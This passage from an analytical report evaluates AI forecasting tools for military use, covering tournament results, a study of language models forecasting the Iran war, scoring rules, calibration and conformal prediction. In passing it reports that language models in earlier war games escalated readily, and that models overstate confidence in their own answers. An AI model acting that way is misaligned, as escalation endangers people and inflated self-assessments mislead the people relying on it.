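| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% | No |

(The third column translates each average score into a typical yes-or-no question.)

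In July 2026 Good Judgment noted that Metaculus professionals had won every contest "by a large margin". That is no longer true, at least for teams. Individual professionals have kept more of their lead. They would have taken nine of the top ten places on a joint leaderboard in spring, and in summer they took six, including the first four.

Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone. In the spring cup, an AI system came third behind two humans on about fifty questions, including whether the United States would attack Iran (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, and had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the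 best humans. With so few questions, luck strongly affects who comes first.

On public questions with clear answers, the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. They are probably much more accurate than the typical official, although nobody has tested both on the same questions. Friedman found that officials were roughly as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took the same survey, and ordinary people score six points lower than the best AI systems on ForecastBench. Officials might do much better with a week and a good staff.

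### Forecasting the Iran war from the news

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the opening of the war with Iran, which began after the models' training data ended. They chose 11 moments from 27 February, the day before the strikes, to 6 March. They collected the news available at each moment from 12 outlets, which grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and gave each model as much of it as fitted within a fixed limit. For each moment, the models answered three to five questions about what would happen next, 42 in all, and gave a probability for each.

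The score is 1 minus the average gap between the probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster gets 1 and one who always says 50% gets 0.5. The five models averaged 0.72:

| Theme | Questions | Average score | Best question | Worst question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 | Will Iran retaliate? (0.88) | Will the US prefer sanctions or diplomacy to force? (0.48) |
| Spread to other countries and new kinds of target | 13 | 0.67 | Will embassies close or cut back? (0.91) | Will Iran leave its nuclear non-proliferation commitments? (0.18) |
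| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 | Will energy importers look for other suppliers? (0.91) | Will international navies escort ships? (0.34) |
| Political signals | 7 | 0.67 | Will the US and Israel target Iran's new leaders? (0.86) | Will bodies such as the EU or UN push for talks? (0.33) |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models were more reliable on economic effects than on political intentions. This is plausible, because a halt in gas exports raises prices through steps that economists understand well, while whether Iran leaves a treaty depends on a few people in Tehran. But the themes differ by at most 0.12, and questions within a single theme differ by as much as 0.73. Each theme has only 7 to 13 questions, so replacing one or two could have changed the ranking.

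The day before the strikes, all five models put the chance of a US attack at between 75% and 90%, though they had some help from an article quoting a source who put it at 90%. On average, they also gave an 81% chance to US strikes and a 52% chance to the US prioritising sanctions or diplomacy over military action. These outcomes aren't exact opposites, but a total of 133% is hard to defend, and it resembles the 110% that Friedman found among officials. When Li and colleagues asked how the crisis would end, the models' answers described a fairly quick diplomatic settlement, with the military build-up serving as leverage. The way a staff officer phrased the question could therefore have determined whether a commander expected war or peace.

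### What the Iran scores leave out

The scoring rule in this study rewards overconfidence. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 70% gets an average score of

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

while one who says 100% gets 0.7. The Brier score would favour the honest answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bold answers can inflate the results, and GPT-5.4's score of 0.63, the lowest of the five, may partly reflect caution.

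The rule also hides errors about rare disasters. On average, the models gave a 9% chance that anyone would use nuclear weapons. No one did, so they scored 0.91, one of the best results in the study. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 15%. A government that believed 15% would behave very differently from one that believed 3%, yet both answers get a high score if no one uses the weapons.

Sixteen of the 42 questions begin with "Could", and none contains a deadline. The answer to "Could the United States deploy ground forces if the conflict escalates further?" is obviously yes, but Li and colleagues scored it by whether the event had happened by mid-March, when they wrote the paper. That gave events as little as about a week to occur. If Iran had left its non-proliferation commitments in April, the models' average forecast of 82% would have looked good.

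The models may also have had access to some later news. In an answer for 28 February, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a 95% chance that Iran would retaliate, and cited Iranian missile strikes on US bases that had already taken place. It also named Mojtaba Khamenei as the new supreme leader, although the study's timeline dates his succession to 3 March. Some websites may have updated their articles after first publishing them. If so, the study counts some answers as forecasts even though the model had already read about the outcome.

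The 42 questions also amount to far fewer than 42 independent tests, because they all concern the same ten days of one war. A ceasefire on 1 March would have changed many of the outcomes together. Many questions were about whether the war would spread or intensify, so a person who expected everything to get worse might also have scored well. Li and colleagues did not ask any human forecasters the same questions, and each model answered only once. Their study is useful evidence that language models can produce sensible forecasts during a war, but it can't show whether they forecast better than an intelligence staff.

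### From public questions to a concealed opponent

A commander might ask whether the brigade across the river will attack this week. Public forecasting tournaments include roughly similar questions. AI systems competed well in a contest that included the question of whether the US would attack Iran, which the US government did not announce in advance. So a concealed decision is not necessarily impossible to forecast.

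But the Iran case was unusually well publicized. The US build-up was the largest in the region since 2003, and hundreds of journalists were writing about it. A brigade commander's plans attract no such coverage, and no betting market offers odds on them. Forecasters of those plans would therefore lack the kind of crowd estimate that raised the scores of ForecastBench's simple models from 51.5 to 68.1.

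*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) shows how much language models depend on outside information. Six models answered 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket without news, search or prices. On events after the training cutoff, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better), which is 11 to 15% better than the 0.216 from always giving the base rate. Newer Claude models did no better than older ones. Only 34 of the later questions were about geopolitics. Scores on those ranged from 0.102 for one Claude model to 0.229 for its successor, but the difference is probably mostly noise.

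An army could replace the missing news with its own intercepts, drone footage and prisoner interviews, which might well improve forecasts more than any market price would. But none of these tests used secret intelligence, so they don't measure how well a model would weigh a doubtful informant's report against a clear photograph, or detect that an enemy had planted both.

Somebody also has to turn the commander's worry into a question with a checkable answer. "Is the enemy up to something?" could become "Will at least 500 enemy soldiers cross the river by Sunday?", but that version would miss an artillery attack. Tournament organisers write the questions before forecasters see them, and Good Judgment points out that ForecastBench doesn't test this skill. Harford argues that people also learn from the process of forecasting, much as a student learns from writing an essay. A staff that has argued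 for an hour about why the enemy might attack will understand the problem better than one that has only read a model's estimate of 35%.

### Questions that begin with "if"

Commanders often need a conditional forecast, such as whether the enemy will still attack if they send reinforcements. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), citing conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that researchers there tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers think the systems have gradually improved but are still worse than top superforecasters, and expect a better measurement within a few months.

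Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Imagine records of 1,000 weeks at a garrison. Its commander usually asks for reinforcements when the threat is high, and the reinforcements always reduce the chance of an attack by 40%:

| | Weeks with reinforcements | Attacks | Weeks without | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threat | 180 | 54 (30%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Low threat | 100 | 3 (3%) | 700 | 35 (5%) |
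| All weeks | 280 | 57 (20%) | 720 | 45 (6%) |

Across all weeks, attacks were more than three times as common when the garrison had reinforcements. A model that learned only the bottom row would correctly forecast more attacks in weeks with reinforcements, and a commander who read this forecast as advice would send the reinforcements home. The commander needs to know how reinforcements affect attacks, which can be learned from the records only if they also include the level of threat.

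Alexander suggests that AI could handle this by forecasting many combinations of conditions. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for software. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method also can't correct for a factor that nobody thought to include, such as a secret order.

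### What simulated crises can test

The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasts in Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, because researchers can go back and try a different option in a game, which is impossible in a real war. They can load a saved game, change exactly one thing and play it forward many times. This shows how often each outcome follows, so they can check whether a model's conditional and causal forecasts were right.

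Crisis simulations instead put language models in the role of decision-maker. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) uses five scenarios that resemble recent wars, such as a great power massing troops on a neighbour's border. Each scenario has 128 versions, one for every combination of high and low values for seven factors, including the chance of victory, support at home and expected deaths. GPT-4o mini was run on each version 100 times, for a total of 64,000 runs, and each time rated its willingness to invade from 0 to 100.

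The average rating was 35. High support at home raised it by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. International condemnation lowered it by almost 10. Of the costs that had a clear effect, civilian deaths had the smallest. The average also differed greatly between models in the same experiment, at 2.1 for GPT-4o and 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A staff that used one of these models to play an enemy leader would have faced a near-pacifist or a risk-taker, depending on the model. These models are now old, and newer ones may agree more.

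Chupilkin's experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have chosen differently. Chupilkin reports that earlier studies, some of which placed AI in war games with human players, generally found that models often escalated readily and were less predictable than humans. Those studies used models that are now out of date.

If a model matched human experts more closely in war games, that would be reassuring about its common sense, but it wouldn't show that the model can forecast what a particular enemy will do. Experts in a war game know that nobody will die, and most have never met the leader they are playing. The real leader may attack even if the model and the experts both hold back in a simulation of the same crisis.

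Failing a simulation is much more informative than passing one. If a model's answer changes when someone rewords the scenario without changing the facts, or if it gives inaccurate odds in a game whose true odds researchers have measured, there is little reason to trust it with a real opponent. Simulations can therefore help a buyer reject a bad tool. To find out whether a tool that passes can forecast what a real enemy will do, the buyer would need a record of such forecasts, made in advance and scored afterwards.

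## How can anyone check whether stated probabilities and ranges are right?

An analyst with a record of forecasts made in advance still has to score many of them together. The result depends on how the analyst groups the forecasts, which scoring method they use, and whether the record leaves out the cases that matter most.

### Building a calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, an analyst sorts past forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and works out how often the event happened in each group. Each group becomes a point on a chart, with the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. If the tool is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Suppose a tool has forecast attacks on a supply road for 200 days:

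| Stated chance of attack | Days | Attacks | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% |

This curve is flatter than the diagonal because the tool's low probabilities are too low and its high ones are too high. This is the usual pattern of overconfidence.

The grouping is easy here because the tool only ever gives one of three probabilities. Most tools give figures like 37.2%, so the analyst has to decide where each group begins and ends. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, show that sorting the same rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger into 9, 10 or 11 equal bands produces three drastically different curves.

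Their remedy uses the data to set the groups. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher forecast has the lower observed frequency. If it rained on 50% of days with a 60% forecast but on only 40% of an equal number of days with a 70% forecast, the two groups become one with a frequency of 45%. Merging continues until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises.

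This method showed that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble clearly overforecast rain in Niamey. When 21 to 42 of the 52 members predicted rain (a probability of 40 to 81%), it rained 48% of the time. When 9 to 20 members did, it rained 12.5% of the time. Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated tool would stray from it by chance. The band is wide because there are only 86 forecasts, and it assumes that the cases are independent.

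### Splitting the Brier score

A calibration curve does not show whether a tool can tell dangerous days from quiet ones. The Brier score covers both, and a little algebra separates them. Suppose a tool gives probability *p* to a group of days, and attacks come on a share *q* of them. Its average score for the group is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the price of stating the wrong probability. The rest would remain even if the tool had stated *q* exactly. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) adds up the groups step by step and arrives at a formula that Murphy published in 1973:

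Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average of (*p* − *q*)² over all forecasts. If *b* is the overall share of days with attacks, discrimination is the average of (*q* − *b*)², and base uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*). On the supply road, *b* is 80 / 200 = 0.4, so:

- miscalibration: 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.2)² + 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.5)² + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.75)² = 0.0095
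- discrimination: 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4)² + 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.4)² + 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.4)² = 0.0475
- base uncertainty: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

The Brier score is therefore 0.0095 − 0.0475 + 0.24 = 0.202. The base uncertainty, 0.24, depends on the road rather than the tool, and someone who gave 40% every day would score exactly that. The tool's score is lower, and therefore better, because its discrimination (0.0475) exceeds its miscalibration (0.0095), which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats as the sign of a useful forecast.

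Miscalibration and poor discrimination need different repairs. If officers learn to read "10%" as 20% and "90%" as 75%, they correct the miscalibration and the score improves to 0.1925. Relabelling the probabilities doesn't improve discrimination, which requires better information about the enemy.

A tool can be badly calibrated and still rank cases usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a language model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, while an estimate of 10% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.093. However, it solved three of the eight problems it rated at 80 to 89% and two of the 42 it rated at 50 to 59%. Someone who could make only a few attempts could have used the ranking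 to choose problems and ignored the percentages.

Calibration on its own can also mislead in a small sample. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pope being elected from 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 wins. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second set of forecasts is more useful but looks miscalibrated, because 20% of the "10%" group won. The Brier score, on which lower is better, ranks the second forecaster ahead, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

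### Scores that reward honesty

A vendor that knows the scoring rule may adjust its forecasts to score better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters cannot expect a better score by stating anything other than what they believe, and strictly proper if any other answer would make their expected score worse.

The algebra above shows that the Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. If *q* is now the forecaster's belief, they can't change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only if they state *p* = *q*. The average gap used to score the language models on the Iran war isn't strictly proper, and neither is simple accuracy, which treats 51% and 99% as the same answer.

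The logarithmic score is strictly proper too, but it penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. The penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0.1 if that probability was 90%, 4.6 if it was 1%, and infinite if it was 0%. An American influenza forecasting contest capped the penalty at 10 to avoid infinities. According to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020), the cap made the score improper.

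A buyer who cares about rare disasters can still choose the wrong tool by relying on a strictly proper score. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 that have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions gets a better score, about 0.1. An army that fears surprise attacks should therefore score rare events separately.

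Contests can also reward overconfidence instead of accuracy. Suppose an army tests twenty tools on a hundred questions about one war and buys the one with the best score, and most of the answers depend on whether a ceasefire holds. A tool whose forecasts assume the ceasefire is certain to hold has a fair chance of a very high score. A tool whose probabilities allow for both outcomes will rarely come first, even if those probabilities are well calibrated. Paleka and colleagues make this argument about the 2024 US election, and quote the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted to playing for first place. They recommend testing over several separate periods, since an overconfident tool is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

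### Scoring ranges

An officer planning repairs needs a prediction interval for the number of trucks that will break down, such as an 80% chance of 10 to 30 trucks. Measuring coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, is not enough to show that the intervals are useful. A forecaster could get exactly 80% coverage by stating "zero to a million trucks" on eight days out of ten and "fewer than zero" on the other two, but the officer would learn nothing from those intervals.

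The interval score also takes width into account. For an interval from *l* to *u* with a stated probability of 1 − *α*, it is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. For an 80% interval, *α* is 0.2, so every truck outside the interval costs 10 points. Suppose 35 trucks break down:

| 80% interval | Width | Penalty | Interval score |
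|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 | 20 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 70 |
| 5 to 45 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Lower is better, so the wide interval wins. If 25 trucks had broken down, the narrow one would have won by 20 to 40.

The factor of 10 gives forecasters a reason to report the 80% interval they actually believe. Raising the top of the interval by one truck always adds one point to the penalty, but removes ten points if the outcome lies above the interval. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%. The same holds at the bottom, so the best strategy is to leave a 10% chance on each side.

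The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the ViEWS competition used, extends the idea to a complete set of probabilities. If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be *x* or less, and *y* is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

where **1**{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the outcome was *x* or less and 0 otherwise. In words, the formula asks "Will it be *x* or less?" for every possible *x*, gives each answer a Brier score, and adds them all up. It is also strictly proper.

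Suppose a forecaster thinks 20 and 40 truck breakdowns are equally likely, and 35 trucks break down. For every *x* between 20 and 40, the forecast gives a probability of 0.5 that at most *x* trucks break down, so the squared error is 0.25. Outside that range the forecast is certain and correct, so the error is zero. The CRPS is 20 × 0.25 = 5 trucks. A forecaster who tossed a coin to pick one of the two numbers would be off by 15 or 5 trucks, an average of 10, so stating the uncertainty halves the error.

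Many organisations collect only intervals rather than full probability distributions. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered American epidemic forecasts, asked each team for a median and 11 intervals. Bracher and colleagues show that a weighted average of the scores for such intervals comes close to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

They also show that good scores can rank the same forecasts differently. For example, one forecast of how many hospital beds patients will need might centre on 60 with a fairly wide spread, and another on 80 with a narrower one. If 190 patients then arrive, the logarithmic score rates the wider forecast as better because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The weighted interval score rates the narrower forecast as better because its range came closer to 190. An army medical planner would probably also favour the narrower forecast, since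 a pessimistic reading of it gives 128 beds, compared with 118 for the wider one.

### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a vendor claims that a tool's 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, but the true figure is 80%. How many forecasts would it take to find out? An analyst first has to choose two error rates. A 5% significance level means a 5% risk of rejecting a tool whose claim is true. A power of 80% means an 80% chance of catching the false claim. With the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards agency, the number is

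((1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1)² ≈ 85

A correction on the same page adds ten forecasts, bringing the total to 85. Even with that many, a tool that misses twice as often as its vendor claims has a one-in-five chance of passing. If the true rate is 85%, the test needs about 316 forecasts.

Checking small probabilities takes far more forecasts. By the same formula, it takes about 980 to find out that events given a 1% chance actually happen 2% of the time. Weather centres can collect that many, but no intelligence staff will ever see 980 possible invasions. A calibration curve requires even more forecasts, because each point on it needs its own sample.

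All these numbers assume independent cases, but forecasts about one war, like the 42 on Iran, tend to come out right or wrong together. If every pair of results has a correlation of *r*, then *n* forecasts are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones when someone estimates a hit rate. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 85 forecasts are worth about nine. More questions barely help, because the formula never exceeds 1/*r*, which is ten in this case. A thousand forecasts about the same war would still be worth fewer than ten independent ones. To learn more, an analyst needs other wars, or at least periods of the same war with little in common.

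### Where the uncertainty comes from

Tools produce probabilities and ranges in several ways, and each method tends to go wrong differently. Weather forecasting shows that ensembles give poor probabilities when their members vary too little.

A staff could also build an ensemble by asking several language models the same question, but agreement between them would be weak evidence because models tend to fail on the same questions. When Li and colleagues put Polymarket questions to six models, the correlation between the models' squared errors averaged 0.42 for events before the end of 2024. It rose to 0.62 for events from mid-2025, which the Claude models had mostly not seen in training.

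Bayesian methods start from a range of beliefs and use data to update them. Suppose one of five engines of a new type fails in its first month. A planner who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would now expect (1 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 29% of engines to fail. Another planner might count 20 engines of an older type, two of which failed, as equally good evidence. That planner would expect (2 + 1) / (20 + 5) = 12%. Both calculations are correct, and five engines are too few to show which starting point was better.

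Bayesian ranges are therefore not guaranteed to contain the outcome as often as they are supposed to. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024) note in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* that the share of outcomes inside such ranges may approach the stated share only as the amount of data grows.

A related technique, evidential deep learning, trains a neural network to indicate how much relevant evidence it has for each answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a summary from the British and American defence research programme DAIS, reports that the technique can detect inputs unlike the training data. This could help a tool warn its users of distribution shift. The summary also reports that accuracy rose when people took over the most uncertain cases. However, the researchers had tested their initial methods only on simulated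 and academic data.

Language models can state how confident they are, but the results depend heavily on what they are asked. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the probabilities that models gave to football results were broadly calibrated. The models also rated their confidence separately, and forecasts with higher ratings were more accurate. The models' favoured result came true 49.8% of the time in the least confident group and 73.1% in the most confident.

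Stated confidence has been much less accurate on other tasks. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' stated confidence averaged 88%. It was too high on hard tasks but too low on some easy ones, where it was 80.5% although 92% of the answers were right. So subtracting a fixed amount from every figure wouldn't correct the errors.

Models also overrate answers they have just given. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured their confidence in each of four answers to a question, only one of which could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. The totals were between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, when a user had proposed the answer, and between 198% and 315% when the model had. An officer who asks a model to rate its own assessment may get a less inflated figure by presenting that assessment as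 someone else's.

Models have been particularly bad at giving ranges. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate quantities with 99% intervals, but only 65% of the intervals contained the true value. Newer models showed the same fault in *CausalDS* (2026), a data analysis test in which every model was weakest at interval calibration. When intervals were in roughly the right place but too narrow, those from GLM 5.3 would have needed to be 1.8 times as wide, and those from GPT-5.5 six to eight times as wide.

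Training may be part of the cause. If developers reward a model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such training will make a model overconfident. Developers can instead use a strictly proper score as the reward, an approach that *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explores.

### Conformal prediction step by step

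Conformal prediction uses a tool's past errors to put ranges around its forecasts, whatever method the tool uses. For example, if software predicts when an enemy supply column will reach the front, conformal prediction can use the errors in its past predictions to give a range of arrival times.

1. Collect 99 past predictions for columns that were not in the training data.
2. Write down how many minutes each prediction was off, ignoring the direction.
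3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 90th smallest. Say it is 90 minutes.
5. Add and subtract it from each new prediction. If the software predicts 14:00, the 90% interval runs from 12:30 to 15:30.

Together with the 99 old errors, the new one makes 100. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90-in-100 chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the column arrives within the interval. This holds even if the software predicts poorly, but the errors are then large and the interval is wide.

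Epstein and colleagues used this approach to correct the language models' intervals. Coverage rose from 65% to the intended 99%, and the interval score fell by 54%. But a short record can't support guarantees of very high coverage. With 99 past errors, the largest one determines the 99% interval, and a 99.9% interval would need at least 999 past errors.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over all cases. Randahl and colleagues built 90% intervals for monthly deaths in each country with a ViEWS model, and then checked peaceful and violent months separately:

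| Method | All months | Months without deaths | Months with deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 92% | 98% | 52% |
| Resampled past errors | 90% | 100% | 29% |
| Poisson distribution | 90% | 99% | 32% |
| Log-normal distribution | 94% | 99% | 63% |
| Conformal, separately for zero and non-zero months | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Four of the five methods failed in at least a third of the months in which people died. There are so few of these months that the failures have little effect on the "all months" column, and a buyer who saw only that column would conclude that every method worked.

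The method in the bottom row sorts past errors by whether anyone died and computes a separate limit for each group. It keeps a possible death toll in the interval if the prediction misses that toll by no more than the limit for its group. The drawback is that the intervals are wider and can have gaps, such as "zero, or 30 to 200 deaths".

### When the enemy changes

Conformal prediction assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An opponent who adapts breaks this assumption. Suppose the software's errors used to be spread evenly between 0 and 100 minutes, so a limit of 90 minutes covered 90% of arrivals. After air strikes on its columns, the enemy varies their departure times, and the errors spread evenly between 0 and 200 minutes. The same limit now covers 45% of arrivals, although the screen still shows "90%".

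Randahl and colleagues randomly shuffled months from 2000 to 2022, which makes the cases nearly exchangeable by design. They call exchangeability a strong assumption that is unlikely to hold fully in practice. A test that kept the months in time order gave similar results, with slightly low coverage at the extremes, but it used only one split of the data.

Adaptive versions adjust the limit after every outcome. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced the method, and *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) analyses a simple form of it. For a 90% interval and a step size of 10 minutes, each miss raises the limit by 9 minutes and each success lowers it by 1 minute. The limit stays level only if there are nine successes for every miss, so long-run coverage settles at 90% however the enemy behaves.

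The miss rate can take many forecasts to settle near its target. If errors never exceed 200 minutes, then by the formula that Gui and colleagues give, the number of misses can differ from the target by up to (200 + 10) / 10 = 21. That is at most 121 misses in 1,000 forecasts, where the target is 100, but it could be 31 in 100 forecasts, where the target is 10. When the enemy begins to vary its departures, the limit has to rise from 90 to 180 minutes, which takes at least ten misses. A larger step would speed this up but make the interval jump around even when nothing has changed.

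The method also does not restore 90% coverage on any particular day. An enemy could run its columns on time for nine out of every ten deliveries, all unimportant, and change the schedule for the tenth, before an offensive. The intervals would then cover 90% of deliveries in the long run but miss every delivery that came before an offensive. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes long-run coverage as the best one can generally hope for when an opponent may choose the data at will.

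Later work has reduced this limitation but not removed it. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds on coverage over shorter periods, but they apply to actual coverage only under the assumption that coverage changes smoothly as the interval widens. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) aims to react faster, but its guarantee is still for the long run. Gui and colleagues prove that any method that forces the gap between actual coverage and 90% to shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of forecasts must give less steady coverage when conditions are stable.

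Adaptive methods also need to learn what happened after each forecast. In a war, that information may come late or never.

### Answers that leak into the test

Waiting for real events takes so long that developers often run backtests, in which a tool "forecasts" events that are already over. A backtest is fair only if the tool has no access to the answers, and Paleka and colleagues found several ways it can get them. Searches limited to old pages can return articles that someone has since updated. Search engines also use present knowledge to rank old pages. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only later.

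The choice of questions can reveal the answers too. Suppose someone testing a tool in 2026 uses only questions that already have an answer, and one of them is "Will this insurgency end before 2035?" The answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2035. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had such a flaw, and at least 10% in another.

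The largest leak is the training data itself. A common check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, since a model with leaked answers should do better on the earlier ones. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) compared five leading models' scores on older and newer events, all after the models' cutoffs, so none of the answers could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, because models know more about the world as it was shortly after their training than as it was a year later. The check can therefore suggest a leak where there is none. It can also miss real leaks, because a model with leaked answers may score equally well before and after its cutoff.

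A partial leak of later news can produce most of the score improvement that a full leak would. Suppose a model would have forecast a 40% chance of an event without the leak, and the event happened. Its Brier score, where lower is better and zero is perfect, would be 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is 75% of the improvement possible with a full leak.

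Zhang and Stadie estimate the size of a leak of answers into a model's training data by checking for a sudden jump in errors at the training cutoff, or by comparing the model with a similar one that had no access to the answers. Both methods worked on leaks they had planted. A cleaner solution is to test a model only on events that haven't happened yet, as *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) does. An army can do the same by storing a tool's dated forecasts where the vendor can't change them. A vendor's demonstration that its current model "would have predicted" the 2022 invasion of Ukraine is very weak evidence of accuracy, because the model's training data probably includes reports of the invasion.

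### Warnings that work and plans nobody tries

Testing a tool on future events avoids the leakage problem, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts were right if people act on them. Suppose a tool gives 100 warnings of a 70% chance of attack, and the commander doubles the guard each time. Attacks follow 30 times. The tool may have been right and the extra guards prevented 40 attacks, or it may have been badly overconfident and the guards made no difference. Every scoring rule would give the tool the same score in both cases.

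An army could run a new tool silently for a few months and score its forecasts before any commander sees them, so that responses to the warnings don't affect the results. Once the tool is in use, a commander with two roughly equal responses to a warning could choose between them at random, which would show how much the response changes the number of attacks. Nobody could reasonably leave a base undefended to collect data, so for serious threats the best evidence may come later from prisoners and captured orders, which can show whether the enemy had planned an attack and called it off.

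Projections have a similar gap. If a tool compares three plans and the commander picks one, the other two never get a score, and this also distorts the score that remains. Imagine that all three plans have a true 60% chance of success, and that the tool randomly puts each at either 50% or 70%. Its estimates are right on average. But the commander picks the plan with the highest estimate, and at least one of the three shows 70% in seven cases out of eight. The chosen plans therefore have an average estimate of

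7/8 × 70% + 1/8 × 50% = 67.5%

and succeed 60% of the time. The tool looks overconfident because the commander keeps choosing its most flattering mistakes, and adding more plans makes this worse.

Some checks don't require knowing the outcome. Suppose a tool gives a 60% chance that the enemy attacks from the north, a 50% chance that it attacks from the south, and a 10% chance that it doesn't attack. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. Someone who trusted them would pay £1.20 for a set of three bets, one on each possibility, that is certain to return only £1. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this kind of guaranteed loss to measure how far a model's probabilities contradict each other. They found substantial contradictions in forecasts about share prices, and irrelevant details in the question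 could make the contradictions ten times larger.

An army could run this test on plans it never carries out and on wars that never start. The test can only expose bad forecasts, though, because a tool that assigned a probability of one-third to each of the three possibilities every day would pass without using any information about the enemy.

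## How should uncertainty be reported, and does it improve decisions?

A well-calibrated probability can still mislead a commander if the staff reports it badly. Suppose a tool gives a 40% chance that the enemy will cross a river by Sunday. Using their countries' official scales, an American analyst would call a crossing "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". The first report may lead a commander to send troops elsewhere, and the second may lead a commander to keep them by the river.

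### Two official scales

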